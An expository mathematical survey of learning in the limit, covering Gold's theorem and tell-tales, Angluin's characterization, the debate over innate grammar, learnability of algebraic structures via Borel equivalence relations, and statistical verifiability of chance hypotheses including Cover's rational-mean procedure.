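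The second collection adds the set of all numbers, which has no tell-tale. For any finite set T and any number *m* outside it, the language "all numbers except *m*" contains T and is a proper subset of the set of all numbers. A demon can therefore withhold 1 until the learner guesses "all except 1", then show 1 and withhold the smallest number not yet shown, and so on. Every number eventually appears, but the guesses never settle. This collection has no finite languages and no increasing chain, so neither Gold's version of the theorem nor Johnson's applies.

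Adding a single string to one language can make an unidentifiable collection identifiable. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) does this to the second collection by adding the number −1 to the set of all numbers and leaving the other languages unchanged. The set {−1} is then a tell-tale for the enlarged set, because any text for that set must eventually include −1.

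A collection of languages has *finite thickness* if each string belongs to only finitely many of them. This condition is easy to check, and it guarantees that every language L in the collection has a tell-tale. The tell-tale can start with any string in L. Only finitely many languages in the collection contain that string and are proper subsets of L. For each of these, the tell-tale also includes a string from L that the subset lacks. For example, the sets of positive multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on have finite thickness because every positive number has finitely many divisors. The number 12 has six, so it belongs to only six of the sets.

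So do Angluin's *pattern languages*. A pattern such as *x*0*x* describes every string obtained by putting the same non-empty string of 0s and 1s in both places marked *x*. No pattern is longer than the strings that match it, so each string matches only finitely many essentially different patterns. This argument fails if *x* may also be empty. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) report in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* that whether these larger pattern languages are identifiable stayed open for many years, until Daniel Reidenbach proved that for some alphabets they are not. The problem of telling, in general, whether a family is learnable has a complexity of its own.

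### When the learner is a program

For an ideal learner, it is enough that tell-tales exist. A program also has to find them, so their existence alone is not enough, as *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) stresses. Angluin considered collections for which a program can decide, given *k* and a string, whether the string belongs to the *k*th language. She proved that some program identifies such a collection if and only if a program can list the members of a tell-tale for each language.

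The listing program need not signal when a tell-tale is complete. The learner can follow the same rule as before, using the part of each tell-tale found so far. It may guess too large a language for a while, but withdraws the guess when the program lists another member of the tell-tale that has not yet appeared in the text.

Lange and colleagues describe three grades of access to tell-tales, each of which matches a form of success:

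| Tell-tales | What some program can achieve |
|---|---|
| They exist | From some point on, every guess is correct, but the program may switch forever between different descriptions of the same language |
| A program can list them | The program settles on one correct description |
| A program can list them and stop when they are complete | The program also never drops a guess that fits the data |

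The gap between the last two rows comes from the halting problem. For each program *k*, let the collection contain the infinite language of all pairs (*k*, 0), (*k*, 1), (*k*, 2), …. If program *k* stops after *s* steps, the collection also contains the finite languages that end at (*k*, 1), (*k*, 2), …, (*k*, *s*). A learner can guess the infinite language while it runs program *k*. If the program stops after *s* steps and no pair beyond (*k*, *s*) has appeared, the learner switches to the smallest language that fits the data. It returns to the infinite language if such a pair appears later.

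This learner may drop a guess that the data have not contradicted. Suppose that some learning program never did so and still succeeded. We could show it (*k*, 0), (*k*, 1), (*k*, 2), ... until it guessed a language containing pairs it hadn't yet seen. If the last pair shown was (*k*, *n*), with *n* at least 1, program *k* could not stop after *n* or more steps. If it did, the language ending at (*k*, *n*) would be in the collection, and the learner would never withdraw its larger guess on a text for that language. So we could solve the halting problem by running program *k* for *n* steps and checking whether it had stopped. Keeping a guess until the data contradict it seems obviously sensible, but the rule prevents a program from finding the truth here, as it does with theories whose predictions are uncomputable.

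### Incomplete texts and lists of guesses

Angluin's condition also has a topological form. The languages in the collection that are subsets of L form a closed set, because a string outside L rules them all out. The languages that contain a finite set T form an open set. T is a tell-tale for L exactly when L is the only language in both sets. So L has a tell-tale exactly when the hypothesis "the target is L" is locally closed.

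Kleinberg and Wei prove that an ideal learner can identify a collection from text if and only if the collection is countable and every hypothesis consisting of a single language is locally closed. Topologists call a space in which every single point is locally closed a *T_D space*. The result also follows from Baltag and colleagues' theorem about locally closed pieces, because an answer consisting of a single language cannot be split and so must itself be locally closed.

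Kleinberg and Wei then drop the assumption that every string of the target eventually appears. A demon chooses a target K and shows only the members of some infinite subset C of K. The learner cannot be sure of finding K, because another language may also contain C. It aims instead to guess, from some point on, only sets that contain C and lie inside K. If C equals K, this is ordinary identification.

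The sets of multiples remain learnable in this sense. The learner takes the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far and guesses the set of its multiples. If the target is the even numbers but the demon shows only multiples of 6, the learner settles on the multiples of 6, which include everything shown and lie inside the target.

The languages "all numbers except one" are no longer learnable. The demon shows only even numbers and withholds 2 until the learner's guess excludes 2, which must happen because the target might be "all except 2". He then shows 2 and does the same with the smallest even number not yet shown, and so on. All the even numbers eventually appear, so the target could be "all except 1". But the learner's guess excludes, infinitely often, an even number that the demon later shows.

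In their characterization for incomplete texts, Kleinberg and Wei apply the T_D property separately to every infinite set C contained in some language. They ignore languages that share only finitely many strings with C and treat languages that agree on C as the same. In terms of tell-tales, each such C must have a finite subset F such that any language containing F and infinitely many members of C contains all of C. An argument like the one about even numbers shows that this condition is necessary.

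A counterexample shows that the condition is not sufficient, so this half of the theorem, as Kleinberg and Wei state it, is wrong. The counterexample uses infinitely many infinite decks of cards. A demon deals from one deck at a time, in a fixed order, and each possible record of how many cards he has dealt from the earlier decks leads to a different next deck. For each record, the collection contains a language consisting of the cards dealt so far and the whole of the next deck. It also contains the language of all cards.

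The demon deals from the first deck until the learner's guess contains no card from any other deck. The learner must eventually make such a guess, because the target might be the first deck alone. The demon then moves to the next deck, waits for the corresponding guess, and so on. Every card he deals belongs to the language of all cards, but the learner's guess omits cards he later deals infinitely often, so the learner fails.

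The collection nevertheless meets the condition. The set of cards dealt shares only finitely many cards with each language other than the largest, so the condition does not apply to those languages. The condition also holds for every other C, because a card from a later deck fixes how many cards from each earlier deck a smaller language can contain. The error in the proof is the assumption that the proposed learner will never use a language that shares only finitely many strings with C.

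Another way to relax Gold's model is to let the learner give several guesses at once. Two guesses are enough for the collection containing every finite set and the set of all numbers, since the learner can name the set of numbers seen so far and the set of all numbers. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) generalizes Angluin's condition to lists of any fixed length *k*, and gives for each *k* a collection that satisfies the condition for *k* + 1 guesses but not for *k*.

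Richer data can help too. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) describes work by Peng and colleagues in which the learner also sees the steps by which a machine accepts each string. This makes languages identifiable at every level of the Chomsky hierarchy, the standard ranking of grammars by the kinds of rule they use. Producing new valid strings without identifying the language is much easier.

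### Does the theorem show that grammar is innate?

Rationalists about language hold that children are born with specific knowledge of what human languages can be like. Empiricists hold that general learning abilities are enough. Many cognitive scientists have read Gold's theorem as an argument for rationalism. Children receive little or no information about which sentences are ungrammatical. If nothing limited the languages they could consider, learning one would be impossible by Gold's theorem. Yet they do learn to speak, so something must limit the languages they consider. Since children need these limits very early, these cognitive scientists conclude that the limits must be innate.

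Johnson examines this argument and finds that several well-known replies to it misunderstand the theorem. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon, for example, attributed the difficulty to the layered structure of sentences, but the sets of numbers above present the same difficulty and have no sentence structure. The difficulty depends on how the languages in the collection are related. If no two languages in an infinite collection share a sentence, the learner can identify the language from the first sentence.

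Gold's theorem covers every learner, including those with biases and limited memories. It therefore covers the kind of learner described by the philosopher Fiona Cowie, who objected that children don't test every logically possible grammar and suggested that general biases, such as a preference for certain kinds of hypothesis, might be enough. The theorem also applies beyond syntax, since the strings can include descriptions of meaning, tone of voice and social context.

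The philosopher Jesse Prinz proposed that children get negative evidence indirectly, by predicting what adults will say and treating a failed prediction as a sign that their rule is wrong. The theorem covers such learners too, because if a learner concludes from a long absence that 2 is not in the language, the demon then shows 2.

Johnson nevertheless rejects the argument for rationalism because it uses "learnable" in two senses. A collection is *identifiable* if some learner succeeds on every text, with no limit on how long it takes. It is *acquirable* if almost any normal child, in almost any normal environment, comes to speak something close enough to the target within a few years. Johnson cites an estimate that a child needs about 4.28 million sentences. No learner could meet a fixed limit like this on every text. If two languages share a sentence, a text can repeat it 4.28 million times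 before including one that distinguishes them.

Identifiability and acquirability do not imply each other. Identifiability requires only one successful learner, which need not resemble a child, but that learner must succeed on every text. The texts on which a child would fail may never occur in a normal childhood. We know that human languages are acquirable, but Gold's theorem is about identifiability. Johnson compares the theorem to Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, which causes no trouble for calculator makers.

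This objection removes the theorem's support for innate grammar without showing that empiricism is correct. Children might still need innate limits because they hear too few sentences or have too little memory, but showing that would take other evidence. The theorem establishes that if a learner is to succeed on every text, the collection of languages it faces must have tell-tales. It leaves open where the limits on that collection come from, and Johnson points out that innateness appears nowhere in Gold's model.

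The distinction also makes Prinz's proposal more plausible as an account of how children learn language, although the proposal fails as a reply to the theorem. Shafer gives the example of children who say "goed" and "eated", which they seldom hear from adults. They tend to ignore corrections, but eventually stop making these mistakes. A child might notice that "go" is common while "goed" almost never occurs, and conclude that "goed" is not a word. Gold's demon could defeat that inference by withholding "goed" for years and then using it, but parents don't choose their words to mislead a particular learner. Shafer therefore recommends a probabilistic definition of learning, in which the long absence of a word can count as evidence against it.

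## Which structure is being shown? Learning problems graded by Borel equivalence relations

In Gold's model, a learner that is shown the number 5 can tell which number it is. In another kind of problem, the names of the objects carry no information, and the learner has to work out how the objects are arranged. Suppose people numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on join a queue one after another, without end, and each may push in anywhere. After each arrival, the learner knows the order of everyone present. The learner is given a list of possible shapes for the completed queue and must eventually settle on the right one.

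A *structure* is a set of objects with relations among them. The completed queue is one kind, a *linear order*, and a graph, in which lines join some pairs of points, is another. Two structures are *isomorphic*, or copies of each other, if renaming the objects of one gives the other. Bazhenov, Cipriani and San Mauro (2021), in *Learning Algebraic Structures with the Help of Borel Equivalence Relations*, study learners who know a countable family of structures, no two of them isomorphic, and see a copy of one member. At stage *n* the learner knows which relations hold and which fail among objects 0 to *n*. The family is *learnable* if some method settles on the right member for every copy of every member.

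Writing the answers as 1s and 0s turns each copy into a data stream, so the hypothesis "this is a copy of A" contains a stream for every way of numbering A's objects. By contrast, an informant who goes through the strings in a fixed order produces only one stream for each language. Any finite collection of languages is identifiable from such streams, but no learner succeeds on some families of just two structures.

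### Two pairs of queues

The order of the natural numbers, ω, has a first element but no last. Its reverse, ω*, has a last element but no first, and the order of the integers, ζ, has neither.

*Classifying different criteria for learning algebraic structures* (Bazhenov, Cipriani and colleagues, 2024) describes a learner for the pair ω and ω*. The learner tracks how long the current first and last elements have held their places. It conjectures ω if the first element has held its place longer, ω* if the last element has, and nothing if there is a tie. In a copy of ω, the true first element appears at some stage and stays first. The last element keeps changing, so from some stage on, the current last element has always held its place for less time than the first, and the learner settles on ω. The same reasoning works for ω*.

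As with the white and black swans, a demon can force any finite number of mind changes but not infinitely many. A queue that kept growing at both ends would be a copy of ζ, which the background assumptions exclude.

If the pair is ω and ζ, the demon wins. Given any learner, he proceeds as follows:

1. He adds people at the back, at least one, until the learner conjectures ω.
2. He adds one person at the front.
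3. He returns to step 1.

If the learner at some point stops conjecturing ω for good, the demon from then on adds people only at the back. The queue is then a copy of ω, but the learner never settles on ω. Otherwise the queue grows forever at both ends, so it is a copy of ζ, but the learner conjectures ω infinitely often.

This is the problem of whether the exceptions ever stop. If we write 1 when a newcomer goes to the front and 0 otherwise, the queue is a copy of ω exactly when only finitely many 1s appear. If ω and ζ are the only possibilities, a method can therefore verify ω in the limit but not ζ.

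### Sentences that tell structures apart

In 2020 Bazhenov, Ekaterina Fokina and San Mauro proved that a family is learnable exactly when each member satisfies a Sigma-2 sentence that every other member fails. In its simplest form, such a sentence is "there are some objects *x* such that, for all objects *y*, a condition on *x* and *y* holds". It may also join countably many conditions with "and", and countably many sentences of this form with "or". For ω, the sentence "some object comes before all the others" is enough, and for ω*, "some object comes after all the others".

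These sentences give the learner a list of refutable claims to work down, such as "person 17 is ahead of everyone else". The converse is more surprising because a learner could in principle rely on the numbering or the order of arrival, but the theorem guarantees that a sentence about the structure alone is always enough.

The criterion also explains why ω and ζ are not learnable as a pair. Suppose ζ satisfies some Sigma-2 sentence. Then certain integers *x* meet its conditions for all *y*. Deleting every integer smaller than the least of these leaves a copy of ω. The conditions still hold there, because removing objects cannot create a counterexample to a claim about all objects. So ω satisfies every Sigma-2 sentence that ζ does.

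The theorem is about ideal learners. Bazhenov and San Mauro have also constructed a learnable pair of structures that no program can learn.

In 2024, Bazhenov and colleagues found similar criteria for other standards of success. Learning without any mind changes requires Sigma-1 sentences, which state only that some finite pattern occurs. For example, if two graphs have infinitely many isolated points, but one also contains a triangle and the other a square, the learner can distinguish them by waiting until it sees one of these shapes.

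They also consider learners that never drop a correct conjecture, as Genin and Kelly's norm against regressive mind changes requires. For a finite family, such a learner exists exactly when any two members differ on some Sigma-1 sentence. The orders ω and ω* satisfy the same Sigma-1 sentences because both contain every finite linear order. A demon can show ω until the learner conjectures it, switch to ω* until the learner conjectures that instead, and then continue with ω forever. Every successful learner for this pair can therefore be made to drop a correct conjecture, which violates the norm.

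### Eventual agreement

Two infinite sequences of 0s and 1s are *E0*-related if they differ at only finitely many places. Bazhenov and colleagues prove that a family is learnable exactly when its isomorphism relation *reduces continuously* to E0. This means that some function turns the data stream of each copy into a new sequence such that each digit depends on only finitely many digits of the data, and two copies yield E0-related sequences if and only if they are copies of the same structure.

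To get such a function from a learner, we assign each structure in the family a sequence, with no two sequences E0-related. For instance, the sequence for structure *i* could have 1s exactly at the multiples of the *i*th prime. At each stage *s*, the function writes digit *s* of the sequence for the learner's current conjecture. Once the learner settles on structure *i*, every new digit agrees with sequence *i*.

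For the other direction, suppose we have the function, and let β*i* be its output on a fixed copy of structure *i*. The claim "the output on the present data agrees with β*i* from place *n* onward" is refutable. It is true for some *n* if *i* is the right structure, and false for every *n* otherwise. An ideal learner can therefore work down a list of these claims for all *i* and *n*, as with the refutable pieces of any other solvable question.

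The Sigma-2 criterion is usually easier to use for deciding whether a particular family is learnable, but the new theorem connects learning to a scale that set theorists already had. Set theorists compare *Borel equivalence relations*, those whose related pairs form a Borel set, by asking which reduce to which. E0 is the next relation on that scale above identity between sequences, and Bazhenov and colleagues take this as evidence that their notion of learning is natural.

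### Replacing E0 by harder relations

A family is *E-learnable* if its isomorphism relation reduces continuously to the relation E. Replacing E0 with harder relations grades the families that no learner can learn. In 2024, Bazhenov and colleagues adjusted the definition so that the reduction has to work only on copies of the family's own members, and the 2021 results still hold.

Replacing E0 with a harder relation does not always make more families learnable. Two sequences, each arranged as a grid with infinitely many infinitely long columns, are E1-related if all but finitely many of their columns are identical. E0 reduces to E1 but E1 does not reduce to E0, yet Bazhenov and colleagues show that exactly the same countable families are E1-learnable and E0-learnable. For each pair of structures in the family, one can choose infinitely many places where their grids differ, with no two of the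 chosen places in the same column. Reading only the chosen places turns E1-related grids into E0-related sequences and keeps unrelated ones apart. E2, which relates two sequences if the sum of 1/(*k* + 1) over all places *k* where they differ is finite, also makes no more of these families learnable than E0 does.

E3 requires each column of one grid to be E0-related to the same column of the other. Using E3 instead of E0 doesn't make any more finite families learnable, because a few columns are enough to distinguish all the members of a finite family. It does make some more infinite families learnable. One example is the family whose members are infinite rows of labelled queues, where each queue is a copy of ω or ω* and at least one but only finitely many are copies of ω*. This family is E3-learnable using one column for each queue.

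No learner can settle on the whole row. The demon starts with a row in which only queue 1 is a copy of ω*, and waits until the learner conjectures it. He then extends queue 2 as if it were ω* until the learner changes its mind, and then as ω until the learner returns to its first conjecture. He repeats this with queue 3, queue 4 and so on. He extends each of these queues as ω* only for a while, so the completed row is the one he started with, but the learner never stops changing its mind.

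The pair ω and ζ requires a relation that ignores the order of the columns. Two grids are *E-set*-related if the same columns occur in both, in any order and with any repetitions. Each person in the queue gets a column that has 0s until someone appears ahead of them and 1s afterwards. The grid also includes every column with finitely many 0s followed by 1s forever. If the queue is a copy of ζ, everyone eventually has someone ahead of them, so only columns of this kind occur. If it is a copy of ω, the first person's column is 0s forever. Grids from the two orders are therefore never *E-set*-related.

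This is "learning" only in a loose sense. Someone who watches the grid being filled in will never know whether one of its columns stays at 0 forever, and conjectures about the queue may never settle. E-set-learnability is better understood as a measure of how far a family is from being learnable.

### Friedman-Stanley jumps

In 1989, Harvey Friedman and Lee Stanley introduced a general construction called the *jump*. The jump of a relation E relates two infinite lists if every item in either list is E-related to some item in the other. E-set is the jump of equality between infinite sequences. The jump of equality between numbers relates two lists if they contain the same numbers. Applying the jump again relates two lists of lists if they represent the same set of sets of numbers.

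Cipriani, Marcone and San Mauro (2025), in *On the Learning Power of Friedman-Stanley Jumps*, determine what every finite number of jumps can achieve. Each further jump allows two more alternating quantifiers in the sentences that distinguish the structures:

| Kind of learning | Families that are learnable in this sense |
|---|---|
| No mind changes | Each member satisfies a Sigma-1 sentence that all the others fail |
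| Settling on the right member (E0) | Each member satisfies a Sigma-2 sentence that all the others fail |
| *n*th jump of equality between numbers | Any two members differ on some Sigma-(2*n* − 1) sentence |
| *n*th jump of equality between sequences | Any two members differ on some Sigma-2*n* sentence |

For example, let ω² be an endless series of copies of ω, one behind another. In ω², someone other than the first person has nobody immediately ahead of them, meaning that for everyone ahead of them, there is someone in between. This is a Sigma-3 claim, and it is false in ω. The two orders satisfy the same Sigma-2 sentences, so even E-set cannot separate them, but the second jump of equality between numbers can.

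For all these jumps, a family is learnable if every pair of its members is. This fails for E0. One counterexample is the family of graphs that consist of infinitely many isolated points and a single path, which may have any finite length or be infinite. Under E0, a learner can handle any two of these graphs but not the whole family, because Gold's demon can lengthen the path each time the learner conjectures its current length. The family is learnable under the first jump of equality between numbers, since the function can list every number up to the number of edges seen so far. The pair ω and ω*, however, is learnable under E0 but not under this jump. The kinds of learning therefore aren't linearly ordered by strength, although the jumps are.

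The same graphs are *partially learnable*, which means that a learner can make the right conjecture infinitely often and every other conjecture only finitely often. The learner conjectures the infinite path whenever a new line appears, and otherwise the finite path with the number of lines seen so far. The pair ω and ζ is not partially learnable. A partial learner for two candidates would name the wrong one only finitely often, so a second learner that always repeated the last candidate named would settle on the right one, which is impossible for this pair.

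### How hard is it to recognize a learnable family?

So far, the level of a hypothesis or family in a hierarchy has determined what a learner can achieve by watching the data. One can also ask how hard it is to tell, from a description of a family and without a data stream, whether any learner would succeed.

Beros (2013), in *Learning Theory in the Arithmetic Hierarchy*, answers it for Gold's problem of learning languages from text. He considers collections of languages for which one program can list the strings of every member. The program's code number describes the collection, so the codes of learnable collections form a set of numbers with its own arithmetical level:

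| What the learning program must do | Level of the set of learnable collections |
|---|---|
| Make one conjecture, which is correct | Sigma-3-complete |
| Settle on one correct description | Sigma-4-complete |
| Give only correct descriptions from some point on | Sigma-5-complete |
| Settle on a description with at most finitely many errors | Sigma-5-complete |

A set is Sigma-*n*-complete if it is Sigma-*n* and a program can translate every other Sigma-*n* question into a question about it. Such a set has no simpler definition.

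The Sigma-3 definition comes from writing out what success requires. There must be a learner that makes a conjecture on some finite data from each language, and its first conjecture must always be correct. A conjecture is correct if every string in either listing eventually appears in the other, which is a Pi-2 condition. Putting "there is a learner" in front makes the statement Sigma-3. So even for the simplest criterion, no program can read a code and settle on "yes" exactly when the collection is learnable.

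Recognizing that a problem is solvable can be much harder than solving it. If a code lists the same language over and over, the learning problem is trivial, because there is only one language to learn. But whether all the listings agree is a Pi-2 question, which no finite amount of checking settles.

*Uniformity in Learning Structures* (Cipriani and Rossegger, 2025) allows this kind of repetition in a sequence of structures by dropping the usual assumption that no two members are isomorphic. A learner sees a copy of some member and names a position in the sequence. One definition of learning requires it to settle on a single correct position, while another lets it switch forever between correct positions. The same sequences are learnable under both definitions.

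Yet no general procedure converts a switching learner into a settling one without knowing the sequence. Suppose that ω and ω* alternate in the sequence, and that a switching learner names ever later positions. If the converted learner settles on position N, we can exchange the structure at N for the other one. The switching learner is still correct from some point on, but the converted learner is now wrong. (Cipriani and Rossegger state the result for any two structures that differ on a Sigma-2 sentence. That is too general: for ω and ζ, the only learnable sequences repeat a single structure, so the converted learner can always name the first position.)

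They then show that the set of all learnable sequences is *Sigma-1-1-complete*, and therefore not Borel. A Sigma-1-1 definition begins with "there is an infinite sequence such that", followed by a Borel condition. Here the infinite sequence is a matching between the objects of two structures, which shows that they are isomorphic. Learnability requires every two members to be either isomorphic or distinguishable in the Sigma-2 way, and allowing isomorphic members makes the set this complex. If only sequences with no two isomorphic members are considered, the set of learnable ones is Borel.

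The proof takes an arbitrary Sigma-1-1 question and builds a sequence of linear orders from it. Every odd position holds a copy of one order, which contains an infinite descending chain. If the answer is "yes", every even position holds a copy of the same order, so a learner can name position 1 without looking at the data. If the answer is "no", the even positions hold orders that have no infinite descending chain but satisfy the same Sigma-2 sentences as the order at the odd positions, and no learner succeeds. Anyone who could recognize learnable sequences could therefore answer every Sigma-1-1 question, even though the learnable sequences in this construction are the easiest possible to learn.

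## Is the coin fair? Chance hypotheses and Bayesian learners

A coin is fair if its chance of landing heads is exactly ½ on every toss, independently of the other tosses. A fair coin could land heads a million times in a row, and so could a coin whose chance of heads is 0.1. No finite run of tosses contradicts a hypothesis that puts the chance strictly between 0 and 1, so by the definitions used so far, "the coin is fair" is neither verifiable nor refutable. Moving to the limit doesn't help. A fair coin and a biased one could produce the same infinite sequence, so "the coin is fair" is not a set of data streams.

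*The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (Genin and Kelly 2017) extends the theory to such cases. A hypothesis becomes a set of probability measures, which for a coin is a set of possible chances of heads. A method may now err, but its probability of error must stay below a bound the inquirer chooses in advance.

### A test of fairness

Suppose that after *n* tosses an inquirer rejects fairness if the observed frequency of heads differs from ½ by more than √((ln *n*)/*n*). At 10,000 tosses this threshold is about 0.03, so the inquirer rejects fairness after more than 5,303 heads or fewer than 4,697.

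If the coin is fair, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a false rejection. The frequency after *n* tosses misses the true chance by more than *t* with probability at most 2e^(−2*nt*²). Here *t*² is (ln *n*)/*n*, so the bound is 2/*n*². These bounds sum to about 3.3 over all *n*, so the expected number of false rejections is finite, and with probability one the test wrongly rejects fairness only finitely often. The probability of any false rejection after toss *m* is less than 2/*m*, so an inquirer who ignores the first 200 verdicts has at most a 1% chance of ever wrongly rejecting a fair coin.

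If the chance of heads is 0.51, the frequency tends to 0.51 with probability one while the threshold shrinks to zero, so the test rejects fairness from some toss onward. This can take a long time, since the threshold doesn't fall below 0.01 until about 117,000 tosses. For a chance of 0.501, the corresponding number is nearly 17 million. No number of tosses is enough for every unfair coin.

"The coin is not fair" is therefore verifiable in Genin and Kelly's sense. A hypothesis H is *statistically verifiable* if, for every error bound α above 0, there is a test that concludes H with probability at most α at every sample size when H is false, and with probability tending to 1 as the sample grows when H is true. A stricter definition requires the error probabilities for all sample sizes to add up to at most α, and the test to settle on H with probability 1 when H is true. Genin and Kelly prove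 that the same hypotheses satisfy both definitions.

"The coin is fair" is not statistically verifiable. To prove this, we let the demon choose the coin instead of the tosses. Suppose that a test outputs "fair" with probability 0.9 after *n* tosses of a fair coin. That probability is a sum of terms of the form *p*^*k*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), one for each sequence of tosses on which the test outputs "fair", so it varies continuously with the chance *p* of heads. The demon can therefore pick a biased coin so close to fair that the test still wrongly outputs "fair" with probability above 0.8.

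The general theorem uses the *weak topology*, in which two probability measures are close if they give nearly the same probabilities to the outcomes that a feasible test can distinguish. For coins, this is ordinary closeness between the probabilities of heads. Genin and Kelly prove that a hypothesis is statistically verifiable if and only if it is open in this topology, and so refutable if and only if it is closed. Their theorem covers measurements as well as coin tosses, provided a measurement has zero probability of falling exactly on the boundary between two verdicts, where no finite precision could classify it.

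### Settling on an answer about chances

The correspondence also holds at the next level of the Borel hierarchy. A hypothesis H is a countable union of closed sets if and only if some method settles on H with probability one when H is true and does not when H is false. Genin and Kelly also prove that a question with countably many answers is solvable in this sense if and only if each answer is a countable union of closed sets.

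For example, suppose we know that the chance of heads is either rational or equal to √2 plus a rational number, as √2 − 1 is. There are countably many candidates, and we can refute each one with a test like the one for fairness. We list the candidates and always conjecture the first one whose test does not currently reject it. With probability one, the tests eventually stop rejecting the true candidate and permanently reject every false candidate listed before it. This is the method of working down a list of refutable pieces, except that a test may stop rejecting a candidate for a while.

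Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements*, use this and four other questions to illustrate how the guarantees differ:

| Question about the chance of heads | Best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Is it rational or irrational? | No test converges to the truth at every possible chance |
| Is it rational, or √2 plus a rational? | Convergence, with no uniform bound on errors in either direction |
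| Is it at most ½, or greater? | Convergence, with a bound on the probability of wrongly answering "greater" |
| Is it below ½ or above ½, if exactly ½ is impossible? | Convergence, with a bound on wrong answers in both directions, but the test may suspend judgement for any length of time |
| Is it below 0.49 or above 0.51? | For any error bound, some fixed number of tosses is enough |

The statistical counterpart of a mind change is a *chance reversal*, which occurs when a method's probability of giving the true answer falls as the sample grows. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a method has a 90% chance of correctly showing that a vaccine works in a trial with 1,000 patients, but only an 80% chance with 1,500. Commonly used tests have chance reversals. Genin proves that in many problems a method can keep every reversal below a chosen bound, and that doing so requires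 following a form of Ockham's razor.

### Is the chance a rational number?

The rational numbers are a countable union of single points, so "the chance is rational" is verifiable in the limit. The irrational numbers are not a countable union of closed sets, and a demon can exploit this. Suppose some test converges to the right answer at every rational chance.

1. The demon picks a rational chance and waits until the test answers "rational" with probability above ⅔.
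2. By continuity, the same is true throughout some small interval around that chance. The demon picks a smaller interval inside it that excludes the first fraction on a list of all fractions.
3. He picks a new rational chance in the smaller interval, waits for the test again, and shrinks the interval to exclude the second fraction, and so on.

The shrinking closed intervals have a point in common. It is irrational, because the demon has excluded every rational number, yet the test classifies it as rational with probability above ⅔ at infinitely many sample sizes.

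Fifty years ago, Thomas Cover found a procedure that comes surprisingly close to what the demon rules out. Cover (1973), in *On Determining the Irrationality of the Mean of a Random Variable*, showed how to make only finitely many mistakes, with probability one, at every rational chance and at all irrational chances outside a set of length zero. A restatement by Leshem (2026), in *Computability Limits of Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, allows the following version:

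1. List the fractions from 0 to 1. Make the *j*th decision after *j*⁶ tosses, and keep it until the next decision.
2. Form an interval around the observed frequency with half-width slightly more than √((ln ln *n*)/(2*n*)), where *n* is the number of tosses. With probability one, this interval contains the true chance from some point on.
3. Find the first fraction on the list that lies in the interval. If it is among the first *j*, conjecture that the chance equals it. Otherwise, conjecture "irrational".

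After a million tosses, for instance, the procedure checks only ten fractions. Cover describes this as Occam's razor with an added option. The procedure chooses the simplest explanation, meaning the earliest on the list, but accepts none if even that one is too complex for the accuracy of the data.

If the true chance is a fraction, the interval eventually excludes every earlier fraction on the list and *j* passes the true fraction's place, so the procedure settles on it. If the chance is irrational, a late mistake can occur only when the chance is within two half-widths of one of the first *j* fractions. The chances this close to one of them have a total length of at most 4*j* half-widths. The decisions are spaced far enough apart that these lengths have a finite sum over all *j*. The chances that are too close infinitely often can therefore be covered by sets of arbitrarily small total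 length, so they have length zero.

Those exceptional chances include irrational numbers with extremely good rational approximations. One is 0.110001000…, which has 1s only at decimal places 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on. Cutting it off after any sufficiently late 1 gives a fraction so close to it that the procedure wrongly identifies the number as that fraction at some later decision.

Cover also tried a version on numbers revealed one digit at a time. With *n* digits known, the procedure checked the first 9^*n* fractions on a list for a match. After one digit it wrongly classified e/10 as rational and 1/7 as irrational. After five digits it classified both correctly. It classified e/10 as irrational because the first listed fraction to match 0.27182 was 109/401, in place 79,911, and the procedure checked only the first 59,049. It still classified π/10 as rational, since 71/226 begins with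 the same five digits, but was correct after nine digits.

Cover hoped the idea would help judge formulas for physical constants. In 1951 Lenz noticed that the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's is very close to 6π⁵, or about 1836.118. The measured value in Cover's paper was 1836.109 ± 0.011. Cover's rule of thumb is to accept such a formula only if its place on a list of formulas, multiplied by the measurement error, is much less than 1. The list must not depend on the measured value. Later measurements put the ratio at about 1836.153, which rules the formula out.

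Kulkarni and Zeitouni (1990) extended Cover's approach to some uncountable sets. Devroye and Lugosi (2002) call the standard of success in this line of work asymmetric, because it permits a few failures on one side of the question and none on the other. Dembo and Peres (1994), in *A Topological Criterion for Hypothesis Testing*, require success at every measure in either hypothesis. They prove that a test that makes only finitely many errors exists if both hypotheses are countable unions of closed sets in the weak topology.

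The converse needs an extra condition. Suppose an instrument returns the same number *x* every time, and we ask whether *x* is rational. Someone who could read *x* exactly would know the answer after one observation, even though the irrational numbers are not a countable union of closed sets. Dembo and Peres excluded such cases by restricting the probability measures. Boeken and colleagues instead restrict the tests to measurements of finite precision, and prove that the criterion then holds in both directions without any restriction on the measures.

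Leshem asks which sets of rational numbers a program can recognize from random data. For any set A of rationals, some program converges with probability one to the correct answer about whether the mean is in A, for every rational mean, if and only if A is limit computable. To recognize such a set, the program uses Cover's procedure to find the mean and a limit computation to find out whether the mean is in A. For the converse, Leshem gives the program the same number *q* forever, which is a possible sequence of data with mean *q*. The program's answers converge to the correct answer about whether *q* is in A, so they are a limit computation of A. Programs can therefore recognize exactly the Delta-2 sets of rationals from random data, the same level that Putnam found for trial-and-error predicates.

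### Certainty by one's own prior

The probabilities above are chances, and the guarantee for the fairness test holds whatever the coin's chance is. A Bayesian learner also has a *prior*, a probability measure that represents her beliefs before she sees any data, and she updates it by conditioning on what she observes.

Suppose she gives probability ½ to "the coin is fair" and spreads the rest evenly over all other chances of heads. If exactly half of 10,000 tosses are heads, the odds in favour of fairness rise to about 80 to 1. The odds fall below even at about 5,150 heads, so she judges the coin more likely biased than fair at roughly half the deviation that the earlier test requires. Whatever the coin's chance of heads, her confidence in the truth tends to 1 with probability one.

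The rational-chance problem has a similar Bayesian solution, which David Blackwell suggested to Cover. The learner divides half of her prior among the rational chances, giving each some, and spreads the other half evenly from 0 to 1. By a theorem of Joseph Doob, her confidence in the right answer tends to 1, except on a set of chances with prior probability zero. Every rational chance has positive prior probability, so she succeeds on all of them. Among the irrational chances, she may fail on a set of length zero, as Cover's procedure does.

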